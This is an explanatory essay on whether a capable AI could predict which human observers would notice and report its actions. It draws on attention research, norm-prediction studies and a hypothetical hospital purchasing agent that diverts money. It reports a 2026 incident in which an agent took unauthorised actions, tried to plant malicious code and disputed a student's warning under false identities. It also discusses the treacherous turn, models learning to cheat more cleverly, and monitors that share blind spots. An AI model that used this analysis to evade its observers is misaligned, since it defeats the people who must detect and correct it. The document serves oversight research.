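# Whether a capable AI could predict and avoid what human observers would notice

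## What would an AI have to predict to stay unnoticed?

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, divides AI oversight into testing systems before release, watching them in use, and investigating when something has gone wrong. Oversight has grown harder as AI systems have become agents, programs built on language models that carry out long tasks on their own, writing and running software, sending messages, and placing orders. Developers have built many tools for watching agents, but some protection comes from people who just happen to be nearby, such as a colleague who thinks a figure looks wrong or a customer who calls to complain. It is an open question how much of that protection would remain if an AI could predict what those people would notice.

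A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. It has a reason to consider who might see its actions, because people who find out what it is doing can switch it off, retrain it or take away its access. An observer is anyone who could see one of the AI's actions or its effects, whether or not watching is their job. The AI's observer model is its prediction of what observers will see, find odd and report. This prediction may be explicit in the written reasoning that many models produce as they work, or it may be represented inside the network without being put into words.

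A misaligned AI may not need to model its observers at all. Researchers debated this in the comments on John Wentworth's AI Alignment Forum post *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022). Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling untrusted AI, argued that people will try to notice an AI that is gathering power. If they fail, the AI is most likely working to keep them from noticing, which requires it to think about what they notice. Wentworth expects AI to become so much more capable than people that it could simply ignore them, much as someone who knows which official to persuade can ignore a small protest that the official will never see. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that an AI running on computers that people can turn off must still avoid all the easy plans that would give it away, and something in the system or its training must explain how it avoids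 them. Shah's reply seems stronger for an agent working inside an organisation, where many people can still stop it.

### From the act to the response

Detection is the whole sequence from exposure to response, and it has five steps. First, the act or one of its effects must come before a person (exposure), which doesn't happen if the only trace is a ledger entry that nobody opens. Second, the person must take it in (perception), since people can look straight at something and miss it. Third, the person must find it odd, which depends on having some idea of what is normal. Fourth, the person must report it to somebody with the power to do something about it (reporting). Fifth, the recipient must believe the report and act on it (response).

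For a single observer, the chance that all this happens is a product:

d = P(exposure) × P(perception) × P(finding it odd) × P(reporting) × P(response)

Each factor is the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. An observer who manages each of five steps four times out of five completes the whole sequence only about a third of the time, because 0.8⁵ is roughly 0.33.

An AI can avoid being exposed by a given person if any one step fails. If a manager never opens a certain file, the AI doesn't need to predict what the manager would have thought of it. If an employee would see and understand the problem but never dare to raise it, the AI only needs to correctly predict that the employee will stay silent.

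When there are several observers, the detection probability of an action is the chance that it leads to detection through at least one of them. The AI therefore stays unnoticed only if the sequence fails at some step for every observer, including people the AI does not know exist. The sequence can fail at different steps for different people, or at the same step for all of them. For example, if five employees report to the same manager and the manager ignores them all, none of their reports leads to detection.

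The steps also call for different kinds of prediction, so an AI could be very good at predicting one and poor at predicting another. Exposure depends largely on rotas, permissions and habits, some of which an organisation writes down. Perception and the sense that something is odd depend on how minds work and on what a person is used to. Reporting depends partly on courage and on what colleagues will think.

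A case from July 2026 went through all five steps, though narrowly. AISI was testing how well AI agents with access to the open internet could solve a hacking challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project.

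Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, noticed the code. Demir was looking for portfolio projects after being turned down for internships by more than 20 employers. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says Demir recognized the code as a trap and posted a warning on the project's page. The agent disputed the warning under false identities. Demir began to doubt the accusation, but checked it with a chatbot and stood by it, and the project's creator rejected the code.

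Any of the steps could have failed. There might have been no exposure if one internship had come through, and a less stubborn student might have withdrawn the report. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on "human vigilance" rather than on a technical barrier. The case is limited as evidence about misaligned AI because the agent was pursuing the task it had been set, though by means its testers would not have accepted, and AISI could not establish when it understood that the people were real. Demir's report also did not stop the agent. Demir thought the culprit was a human hacker until AISI got in touch. AISI's security staff ended the runs after they separately noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. They shut everything down within an hour.

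### Two arguments about what an AI could know

The agent may have failed because it was a poor judge of people, or because no judge of people could have foreseen Demir. There are arguments for each explanation.

Those who expect AI to predict its observers well can argue that people overlook things in regular ways and have written about this at length, in sources such as accident inquiries, fraud trials and office manuals. A system that learns to predict human writing must learn those patterns, and it will know a wider range of them than any one person does. When developers penalise the bad behaviour they catch during training, they may also teach the system either to behave well or to recognise which behaviour gets caught.

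The best-known version of the underlying worry comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. Bostrom imagines researchers who test an AI in a closed environment, find that it cooperates more as it becomes more intelligent, and conclude that more intelligent systems are safer. But an AI with other aims would also cooperate while it was weak, and would act on those aims only once it was strong enough to succeed. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. In the strategic version, the AI must be able to judge what its testers will find reassuring and when their disapproval no longer matters. Bostrom wrote before today's language models and relied on strategic intelligence in general, so the point about training on human records is a later addition to the argument.

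Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a version of this worry closer to ordinary practice in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on the blog Cold Takes. Suppose an AI sometimes deceives its users, and developers find fewer deceptions after changing its training. The AI may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at predicting when it would get caught, so that it deceives only when it would not. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and looked unusually clean until an investigation, more than five years after his last win, found doping throughout his career.

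Karnofsky sees some use in the third outcome, because an AI that behaves whenever it expects to be caught will behave most of the time if people audit widely enough. There is some evidence that training can go wrong in this way. In lectures reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, argued that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. But this is evidence about how models adapt to graders that judge them repeatedly during training, and an AI gets no such practice with a student who passes by once.

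The opposing argument starts from that student. Detection often depends on a particular person being in a particular place on a particular day and knowing things that no record contains. An AI can't learn those things by reading more records. It could be right about people in general and still be caught by a single person it was wrong about.

Writers who stress the limits of prediction have mostly addressed this question indirectly. The research group AI Impacts approached it through chaos, in which tiny initial differences in some systems grow until any forecast is worthless. In pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it strikes a disk, so after ten strikes it has grown almost ten million times. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that no amount of intelligence can remove certain limits on predicting the human brain. *Chaos in Humans*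 (2023), also from AI Impacts, concludes that if people are chaotic, even a superintelligence could not reliably predict what a particular person will do in the long run. It also calls the strong version of this claim clearly false, since some human behaviour is predictable far in advance. A reply titled *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits an AI's powers but denies that the limits would stop it from outsmarting humanity.

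Chaos seems the weaker reason to doubt that an AI could go unnoticed. To escape a nurse's attention, an AI needs to estimate how likely the nurse is to open a certain cupboard this afternoon, not forecast the nurse's thoughts a month ahead. Such estimates can be accurate even when exact forecasts are impossible.

The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein grants that a powerful AI with rich enough data might give an accurate range of probabilities even within a complex system. He says these ranges may narrow as AI improves, but for some problems they will never narrow much. Sunstein treats the dispute over AI prediction as a continuation of the one over central planning, in which critics of planning argued that no central office could gather what people on the spot know about their own part of the economy. If that argument also applies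 to predicting what observers will notice, an AI would be limited more by missing information than by insufficient intelligence.

How firm that limit is depends on what the AI has access to. An agent that reads an office's mail and handles its orders is, in a sense, on the spot too, and learns things that no outsider could. So the two arguments don't necessarily contradict each other. They differ mainly on how much detection comes from typical people doing typical things and how much from the exceptions.

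### When the watcher is a model too

All this matters less to the extent that machines do the watching, and they already do much of it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that one advanced AI agent is now typically used to monitor another. OpenAI says its monitor covers about 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic, while people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). No human staff could read as much as OpenAI's monitor covers.

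An AI monitor may be too similar to the model it monitors. If the two learned from similar data by similar methods, they may make mistakes on the same cases, and the monitor then adds little. Help Net Security describes an analysis, by researchers at Oxford and the organisation SaferAI, of one way this could happen. Agents write code, tests and documentation, and as these accumulate, reviewers come to use them as the standard of what is normal. The tests meant to catch an agent's consistent blind spots can then have the same blind spots. The researchers worked from developers' public disclosures, so their analysis shows how the problem could arise but not how often it does. Karnofsky raises the worse possibility that much more advanced systems might coordinate so well that using one to supervise another would be hopeless.

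Demir's experience suggests the opposite, though it is only one case. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, confirmed the student's suspicion even though the agent that wrote the malicious code also ran on an Anthropic model, so the two did not share a blind spot that time.

Monitors may also be becoming less effective. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's tests of new models that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. In May 2026 AISI had concluded, partly from 25 expert interviews, that existing oversight methods largely worked but depended on conditions that were likely to weaken.

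Even when an AI monitor has access to an action, detects it and judges it odd, the response usually still depends on people. OpenAI's system, for example, passes serious alerts to human responders. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model in training reached the live internet in September 2026, the system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

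Human observers are particularly valuable because their mistakes have a different origin from an AI's. A storekeeper who counts boxes has blind spots, but they did not come from a language model's training data. That independence can weaken when an agent submits its work with its own explanation, because human reviewers tend to accept the explanation, according to Help Net Security.

### Five people in a hospital

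In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI agent to buy its supplies. The agent chooses among approved suppliers, places orders, checks invoices and releases payments below a set limit. It has developed a goal of its own that money would help it achieve, and it diverts small sums from the supplies budget. However it does this, the effects could reach five people, none of whom has the job of watching the agent.

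| Observer | What comes before them | What they know from experience | Where detection may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | Payments and monthly totals | How this hospital's spending usually runs | A small sum may not look odd |
| Storekeeper | Deliveries and shelves | What each ward gets through, and when | Queries about stock go to purchasing, which is now the agent |
| Ward nurse | The supply cupboard | What patients needed last night | There is little time to report, and no reason to think of money |
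| Supplier's clerk | The hospital's orders and payments | How other hospitals order | The clerk works for another firm and may not think it worth a call |
| Outside auditor | A sample of the records, once a year | What has gone wrong at other clients | Most payments never enter the sample |

The agent would be able to predict some observers better than others. Accountants and auditors work by published standards, and a language model's training data will have included a great deal about what they check. The agent also has access to the accountant's messages. It may have little information about the nurse beyond a name on a rota, and perhaps not even a name for the supplier's clerk. But the nurse's and the clerk's suspicions are also the least likely to reach anyone who could act on them.

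## How predictable are the lapses of human attention?

In the hospital example, the accountant, the storekeeper and the nurse can report only what they notice, and people often miss things. Psychologists have studied such lapses for more than 75 years. Many of them recur across groups of people, so an AI trained on the research would know a good deal about them. Knowing that a particular accountant will miss something this afternoon would be much more useful than knowing that half of all people will miss it, but far less evidence supports such specific predictions.

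### Missing what is in plain view

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a visible but unexpected thing while attending to something else. The best-known demonstration is *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999), in which observers watched a 75-second video of two teams of three passing basketballs, one team in white shirts and one in black, and counted one team's passes. About 45 seconds in, either a woman with an open umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the players for five seconds. Of the 192 observers, 46 percent failed to notice.

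The share of observers who noticed varied widely across the 16 versions of Simons and Chabris's experiment, from 8 percent in one to 100 percent in another. Each version had only twelve observers, so these figures are rough, but the comparisons between larger groups are clear. Noticing fell from 64 to 45 percent when observers had to count bounced and thrown passes separately. The gorilla was black, and 58 percent of the people watching the black team saw it, compared with 27 percent of those watching the white team.

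*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found the same effect of colour. In one experiment, people counted how often black or white squares bounced off the edges of a frame while an extra shape crossed the screen. The shape was missed by 29 percent of people when it matched the colour of the squares they were following, and by 87 percent when it matched the squares they were ignoring. So an AI that knew what somebody was doing and looking for could predict what that person would miss much better than one that knew only the overall average.

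Experts also miss things they aren't looking for. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, researchers asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, and inserted an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last case. Eighty-three percent of the radiologists did not notice the gorilla, and most of those who missed it had looked directly at it.

Whether experience helps seems to depend on what the unexpected thing is. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated traffic stop in which about 58 percent of police trainees missed a gun lying on the dashboard, compared with a third of experienced officers. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found the opposite with fingerprint analysts, who were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla placed in a print. Police officers need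 to notice guns, but the analysts had probably learned to filter out anything that doesn't help them match prints. The hospital's accountant may likewise be very good at spotting a wrong total but no better than anyone else at spotting a strange delivery.

*Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* reports that whether people watching security cameras noticed an unexpected event depended more on its relevance to their task than on their experience. Of 171 participants, 66 percent missed the event. When it was relevant to their task, 55 percent missed it, compared with 79 percent when it was not. Experienced operators did no better overall than people who had never done the job.

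Predicting which individuals will notice is harder. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 38 articles in which scores on standard cognitive tests were almost unrelated to who saw the unexpected object. Kreitz, Furley and colleagues (2015), in *Inattentional Blindness and Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities*, found that working memory predicted noticing in only one of their tasks, and only weakly. A language model simulating a particular person would therefore have no obvious trait from which to predict whether that person would notice.

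It would also be short of data, because researchers can't measure one person's inattentional blindness repeatedly. Once an experimenter asks participants whether they saw anything unusual, they start looking for unusual things. Each participant supplies only one usable trial, so the rates in this research describe groups.

### People who see more than they say

Researchers usually classify people in these experiments by asking whether they noticed anything. Nartker and colleagues suspected that some who answer "no" have seen something but aren't sure enough to say so. They ran five experiments with more than 25,000 people. In the first, participants judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer, and on the fourth round a red line appeared off to one side. Nearly 29 percent said they had noticed nothing unusual. The team then told these people there had been a line and asked which side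 it was on. 63.6 percent got it right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

That result would occur if roughly a quarter of these people knew the answer and the rest guessed, or if most of them had a faint impression. Nartker and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. In a later experiment, even people who were highly confident they had seen nothing did better than chance as a group.

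Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates how well people can tell signal from noise (sensitivity) from how much evidence they want before saying "yes" (their criterion). Let H be the share who say "yes" when something was there and F the share who say "yes" when nothing was. The function z turns each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Then:

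sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A criterion of zero means no bias, and a positive criterion means a bias towards answering "no". In the largest experiment, H was 0.71 and F was 0.073, so z(H) is about 0.55 and z(F) about −1.45. That gives a sensitivity of 2.0 and a criterion of 0.45. People could tell the two situations apart fairly well but were reluctant to say they had seen something.

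This makes the boundary between perceiving and reporting less firm than the five steps of detection suggest. An observer model built on experiments that counted every "no" as a failure to perceive would overestimate how much people miss. It would also wrongly predict how they answer a better question. A storekeeper who has mentioned nothing odd about a delivery might still answer correctly if a colleague asked whether the boxes came from the usual firm.

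### Rare targets

People also miss things they are looking for, especially when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, drew wide attention to the problem with an experiment in which people looked for tools among overlapping, see-through photographs, a rough imitation of X-rayed luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a mock baggage task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent.

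People miss a larger share of targets as the targets get rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game with 78 forbidden items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. This low-prevalence effect also occurs in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and has proved hard to reduce, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

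*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see what changes in searchers when targets are rare. Their ability to tell a target from a non-target (sensitivity) hardly changed, but they required much more evidence before reporting a target, a shift in criterion of about 1.8 standard deviations. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests that some studies with weak results were not published and that the true shift is smaller.

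The shift was also larger when experimenters told participants after every trial whether they had been right. People who are repeatedly told they were correct to answer "nothing there" learn how rare the target is. Few workers get such feedback. The nurse never learns which of last month's ordinary-looking deliveries were ordinary. People may therefore miss rare events less often at work than in the laboratory.

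Researchers disagree to some extent about why people miss rare targets, and the cause affects how well an AI could predict these misses. If people miss rare targets because they become reluctant to report them, the size of the effect depends on how often such targets occur, which an AI with access to the records could estimate. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to drifting attention, based on tests with 60 people. An AI could learn much less from records about when someone's mind will wander.

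Stable differences between people seem to matter more in searches for rare targets than in inattentional blindness. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* found that some people are predictably better at finding rare targets than others. Hults and colleagues mention that more conscientious airport screeners missed fewer items in a search task. An AI with detailed information about its observers might therefore predict how reliably each of them would find something they were checking for, but still be poor at predicting which of them would notice something unexpected.

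### Long watches

The oldest finding in this field is that people get worse at watching over time. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

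The reason for the decline remains in dispute. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from noise, or more reluctant to report one, or they may stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate expect that no single explanation will cover every case. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, note that the share of signals people catch doesn't by itself show whether they have become less able to tell signals from noise or more reluctant to report them. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still list the cause among the field's central open questions.

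There is also some doubt about whether the decline happens at work. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 indexed studies of the subject but only four that had observed real work. One of those, on wartime radar operators, found a clear decline. A later radar study and one of airport screeners found none. A Norwegian study of breast screening found a small drop in cancers detected as sessions went on.

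Taylor-Phillips and colleagues examined the records of 360 experts reading breast scans from 1,069,566 women in England. The rate at which the experts found cancers did not fall over as many as 200 women in a row. Their reading time fell from about 74 seconds per woman to 55, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66 percent at the start of a session to 3.24 percent by the two-hundredth woman. In part of the data, two experts read the same scans in opposite orders and both showed this pattern, so differences between the women at the start and end of a session did not cause it.

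These experts did not miss more cancers as they tired, though an AI that had absorbed seventy years of laboratory papers would probably have predicted that they would. They differed from Mackworth's observers in at least two ways that could matter: they worked at their own pace, and they took breaks when they chose. Their criterion did change predictably, as they grew more reluctant to call a woman back. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the same change might have caused some cancers to be missed in Norway, because readers there started from a different threshold. So even a correct general rule about attention can give the wrong forecast for a workplace if the forecaster doesn't know the local starting point.

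### Would the same person miss it again?

A person's miss rate alone doesn't show whether they miss things at random or keep missing the same things. An AI could in principle learn to predict repeatable misses, but it could know only how often random ones occur.

Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, separated the two by showing people the same displays twice. Participants looked for a letter T among many Ls. Suppose someone misses a share P₁ of the targets the first time, P₂ the second time, and P₁₂ both times. If the misses are random, P₁₂ should equal P₁ × P₂. If they are fully repeatable, P₁₂ should be as large as the smaller of P₁ and P₂. For anything in between, the share of targets that this person reliably fails to find is:

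d = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂)

(This d is unrelated to d′ and to the chance of detection in the previous section.) Suppose someone looks for the same targets twice and misses 10 percent each time. They would miss 1 percent both times if their misses were random, and 10 percent if their misses were fully repeatable. If they miss 4 percent both times, d is about 0.036, meaning they would reliably miss between 3 and 4 percent of the targets and miss others by chance.

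When the letters stood out clearly from a plain grey background, the misses were almost entirely random. When the letters varied in brightness and the background was mottled, like a breast scan, people made both random and repeatable misses, and the repeatable ones were mostly of faint targets. Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, then tested whether the faint target or the whole scene caused the repeatable misses. They showed 22 people displays with two targets, each display twice. When one target was faint, people made an error both times on 17.8 percent of displays, against 4.8 percent when both were clear. People tended to miss the same target again, so the cause was the faint letter itself.

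"Random" here means only that the display doesn't determine the outcome. A stray thought or a blink might, but an AI would need to know about it. Without that knowledge, the AI can do no better than the miss rate for clearly visible evidence, however much it knows about human vision.

Random misses are also a problem for an AI that needs everybody to miss something. If five people each had a 46 percent chance of missing an event, the rate in the gorilla experiment, and their lapses were independent, all five would miss it only about 2 percent of the time. If the event is hard to see, their lapses will not be independent, and the chance that all five miss it could be much higher.

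### Software that already exploits the gaps

Engineers have built products around the limits of human perception for decades, mostly to save space or money. These products show under what conditions software can use regularities in what people fail to perceive.

An MP3 encoder cuts a recording into slices lasting a few hundredths of a second and splits each slice into bands of pitch. Loud sounds mask quieter ones close to them in pitch and time, so the encoder uses a model of hearing to estimate how much noise each band could carry before a listener would hear it. It then stores each band only as precisely as that estimate requires, which puts the errors where listeners are least likely to hear them. At a common setting, the file is about an eleventh the size of the original on a CD. At settings that keep more data, most listeners can't tell it from the original. Trained listeners do better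 because they know which faults to listen for, such as a faint smear of noise just before the click of a castanet. For this reason, audio engineers use trained listeners to test new encoders.

Virtual-reality designers use a technique called redirected walking to fit a large imaginary world into a small real space. The software tracks the walker's head and turns the view slightly more or less than the head has turned. Walkers correct for the difference without realising it, and can follow a wide curve while believing that they are going straight. In early experiments, the tightest curve that people did not notice had a radius of a little over 20 metres, which is too wide for most rooms. That figure is an average, and some people notice gentler curves, so a designer who wants nobody to notice has to keep the radius well above 20 metres.

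Other programs work with change blindness, the failure to notice a difference between one view and the next. Simons and Chabris describe an experiment in which people were giving directions to a stranger when two others carried a door between them. Somebody else took the stranger's place as the door passed, and the people giving directions often didn't notice. Computer-graphics researchers have since written software that alters a photograph so that the change is about as hard to find as the user requests. The software estimates how strongly each part of the photograph draws the eye and how cluttered the surroundings are. When the researchers tested it on viewers, its difficulty ratings broadly matched how hard people found it to spot the changes.

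Gaze prediction is the closest of these to an observer model. A typical system, trained on recordings of many people's eye movements, maps how likely each point in an image is to attract a look. When people freely view photographs, the best maps predict where they will look nearly as well as a forecast based on where other viewers looked. Some newer systems also use a sample of one person's past eye movements to predict where that person will look and in what order. The sample helps because people have lasting habits, such as looking early at faces or text.

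Models of visual search try to predict mistakes. *Covert-attention shifting superseded* presents a simulated searcher with limited peripheral vision, moving eyes and a strategy for each task. The human errors it has to account for follow regular patterns on average, though individuals vary widely. People report a target that isn't there only 1.4 percent of the time, and in the harder tasks they miss more targets as the number of items on the display grows.

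Knowing where people look is not enough to know what they notice. Most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it. In a study by the psychologists Gustav Kuhn and Benjamin Tatler, a magician made a cigarette vanish by dropping it in full view. Most people missed the drop the first time and saw it when the trick was repeated, and where they were looking did not explain who saw it. Familiarity also helped people notice more in an older version of the basketball experiment that Simons and Chabris describe. Only 21 percent of people (6 of 28) noticed a woman with an umbrella when the task was new to them, but 48 percent did after two practice rounds. Office workers have years of practice at their tasks, so experiments on newcomers may underestimate how much they notice.

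The engineers also have advantages that an AI agent in a hospital would lack. The encoder has the entire recording, and the headset supplies everything that the walker sees. A purchasing agent doesn't know whether the nurse is looking at the cupboard or at a patient, unless it has cameras. Engineers can test a setting on volunteers and adjust it if they complain. Occasional failures also matter less to them. An encoder is still good if one listener in a hundred can hear what it changed, but a misaligned AI could be found out in any large organisation if one colleague in a hundred would notice and report its actions.

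## Can AI predict what people will find out of place?

Whether a storekeeper finds a delivery unusual depends on what the storekeeper expects. Some expectations are social norms, which are mostly unwritten rules that millions of people share about what is acceptable where. Others come from the routine of one workplace, such as which firm delivers on Tuesdays. Language models are very good at estimating what the average American thinks of everyday behaviour. They are worse at estimating how people differ and who would act when someone breaks a norm. There is less evidence on how well they could predict the habits of a particular office.

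### The average judgement

In January 2023, 555 Americans rated how appropriate it is to do ordinary things in ordinary places, on a scale from 0 to 9. Each person rated 50 of 555 scenarios, which combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. For *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates explained 89 percent of the variation in the averages and were off by 0.68 points on average. All 555 participants had larger average errors. Three later models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were each more accurate than at least 96 percent of the participants.

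This comparison favours the models, because they were trying to guess the average rating while the participants were giving their own opinions. The average rating for reading in class was 7.9, so a participant who dislikes it and answers 4 gets an error of 3.9 points, even if that participant knows that most people don't mind. Strimling and colleagues argue that such ratings mostly reflect what people take the shared norm to be, not their personal taste. They accept that future research could give people and models the same task.

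The team's next study, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), compares six models with 320 people who estimated the population's averages for the same 555 scenarios. The models still clearly beat the average person. Many people gave extreme answers, treating a behaviour as simply right or wrong even though the question was about an average.

People and models also made different kinds of mistakes. People's errors mostly differed from person to person and tended to cancel out, so averaging many people's estimates greatly improved accuracy. Averaging the models' estimates helped little because their errors were similar from one run to the next and even from one model to another. Groups that combined people and models did best.

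A standard formula shows why shared errors matter so much. Suppose that every estimator's errors have the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two estimators have a correlation of ρ. The average of n estimators then has an error variance of:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

In the 2025 study, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with a mean of about 0.49. At that mean, averaging four models' predictions would leave about 62 percent of a single model's error variance, and averaging a thousand would still leave 49 percent. Averaging the predictions of four people whose errors were unrelated would leave 25 percent. An AI could therefore learn little about its own misjudgements of people by comparing its predictions with those of other models.

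Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. Participants gave reading in church an average of 6.4, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7, and two of the three later models were also far too low. Strimling and colleagues think the participants had hymns and scripture in mind, while the models interpreted it as someone reading alone during the service. All four models also predicted too low a rating for mumbling at the movies. People generally disapprove of mumbling, but in a cinema it is more considerate than talking at a normal volume.

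### Who would object

An AI could estimate the average rating of a change perfectly and still not know whether anyone would object. Suppose two changes to how a hospital ward stores its supplies each get an average rating of 4.5 from the ward's twenty nurses. Every nurse gives the first change a 4 or a 5, and nobody feels strongly enough to complain. Ten nurses give the second change a 9 and ten give it a 0, and some of those who gave it a 0 will probably complain.

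Some older evidence suggests that models are worse at estimating how divided people are. In *Empirically evaluating commonsense intelligence in large language models with large-scale human judgments*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) used 4,407 statements that people might regard as common sense. They asked 2,046 people and 34 models whether they agreed with each statement and whether most others would. People often disagree about claims that sound obvious. Only 12 of 21 agreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up". The researchers then treated each model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of a simulated population that would agree. The best correlation between simulated and real agreement across the statements was 0.43. The human scores had a reliability of only about 0.60, so no model could have matched them perfectly.

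Nguyen and colleagues also found that 24 of the 34 models they tested had less common sense than the median person. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results on social norms, because half of each model's score depends on sharing the majority's opinion, and a model can predict an opinion without sharing it. The models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

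A newer study, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), tested whether models can predict how norms differ between societies. It used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, estimated the average rating in each society. Their estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the survey ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33.

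The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, which would give models more to learn from. Asking in the local language helped only modestly. None of the four models reproduced the difference the survey found between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or Arabic. The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and about 70 percent of respondents in a typical society were students. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 about students specifically, its estimates hardly improved.

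Differences between two hospital wards are probably harder to learn from general training data than differences between two countries, since far less has been written about individual wards. A model that treats Algeria and Saudi Arabia as nearly alike may well treat two wards as identical. But an agent that reads both wards' messages every day would have better information than the models in this study, which had only the name of a society and a description of the scenario.

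### Who would do something about it

People who find something odd don't always act on it. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, tested whether models can predict how people will respond. They took 450 short descriptions of people breaking everyday norms, based on situations from Reddit, and asked 871 Americans how various observers would react. The possible responses included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person and informing an authority.

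People's expectations depended heavily on how well the observer knew the person. They expected family and close friends to do nothing 22 percent of the time, coworkers and acquaintances 38 percent, and strangers 60 percent. They also expected more gossip than they approved of.

Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted punishment where people expected observers to do nothing, and they agreed with people least about strangers. Several also predicted that a moderately strong emotion would almost certainly lead to action, whereas in people's answers the chance of action rose gradually as the emotion grew stronger. Rai and colleagues suggest that training text may contain more outrage than everyday restraint, or that later training rewards models for condemning bad behaviour, but did not test either explanation.

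The study compares models with people's expectations, not with what observers actually did. Rai and colleagues point out that people often overestimate how readily others enforce norms. If the 871 raters overestimated this too, strangers do nothing even more often than the raters expected, and the models are further from the truth than the study suggests.

In the hospital example, the supplier's clerk is nearly a stranger. An AI with the bias that Rai and colleagues found would overestimate the chance that the clerk calls about an odd order, and might hold back from an action the clerk wouldn't have questioned. That would help the hospital, but only until better training data removed the bias. The findings may not apply well to workplaces, because asking about an order isn't a punishment. A clerk who would never confront a stranger about bad manners might still make a routine call about a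 wrong quantity.

### Judging people by sight and sound

In all these studies, researchers had already summarised the behaviour in a sentence. A nurse has to sense from posture, tone of voice and timing that a colleague is behaving oddly. To predict the nurse's reaction from a camera feed, an AI would have to perceive the scene much as the nurse does.

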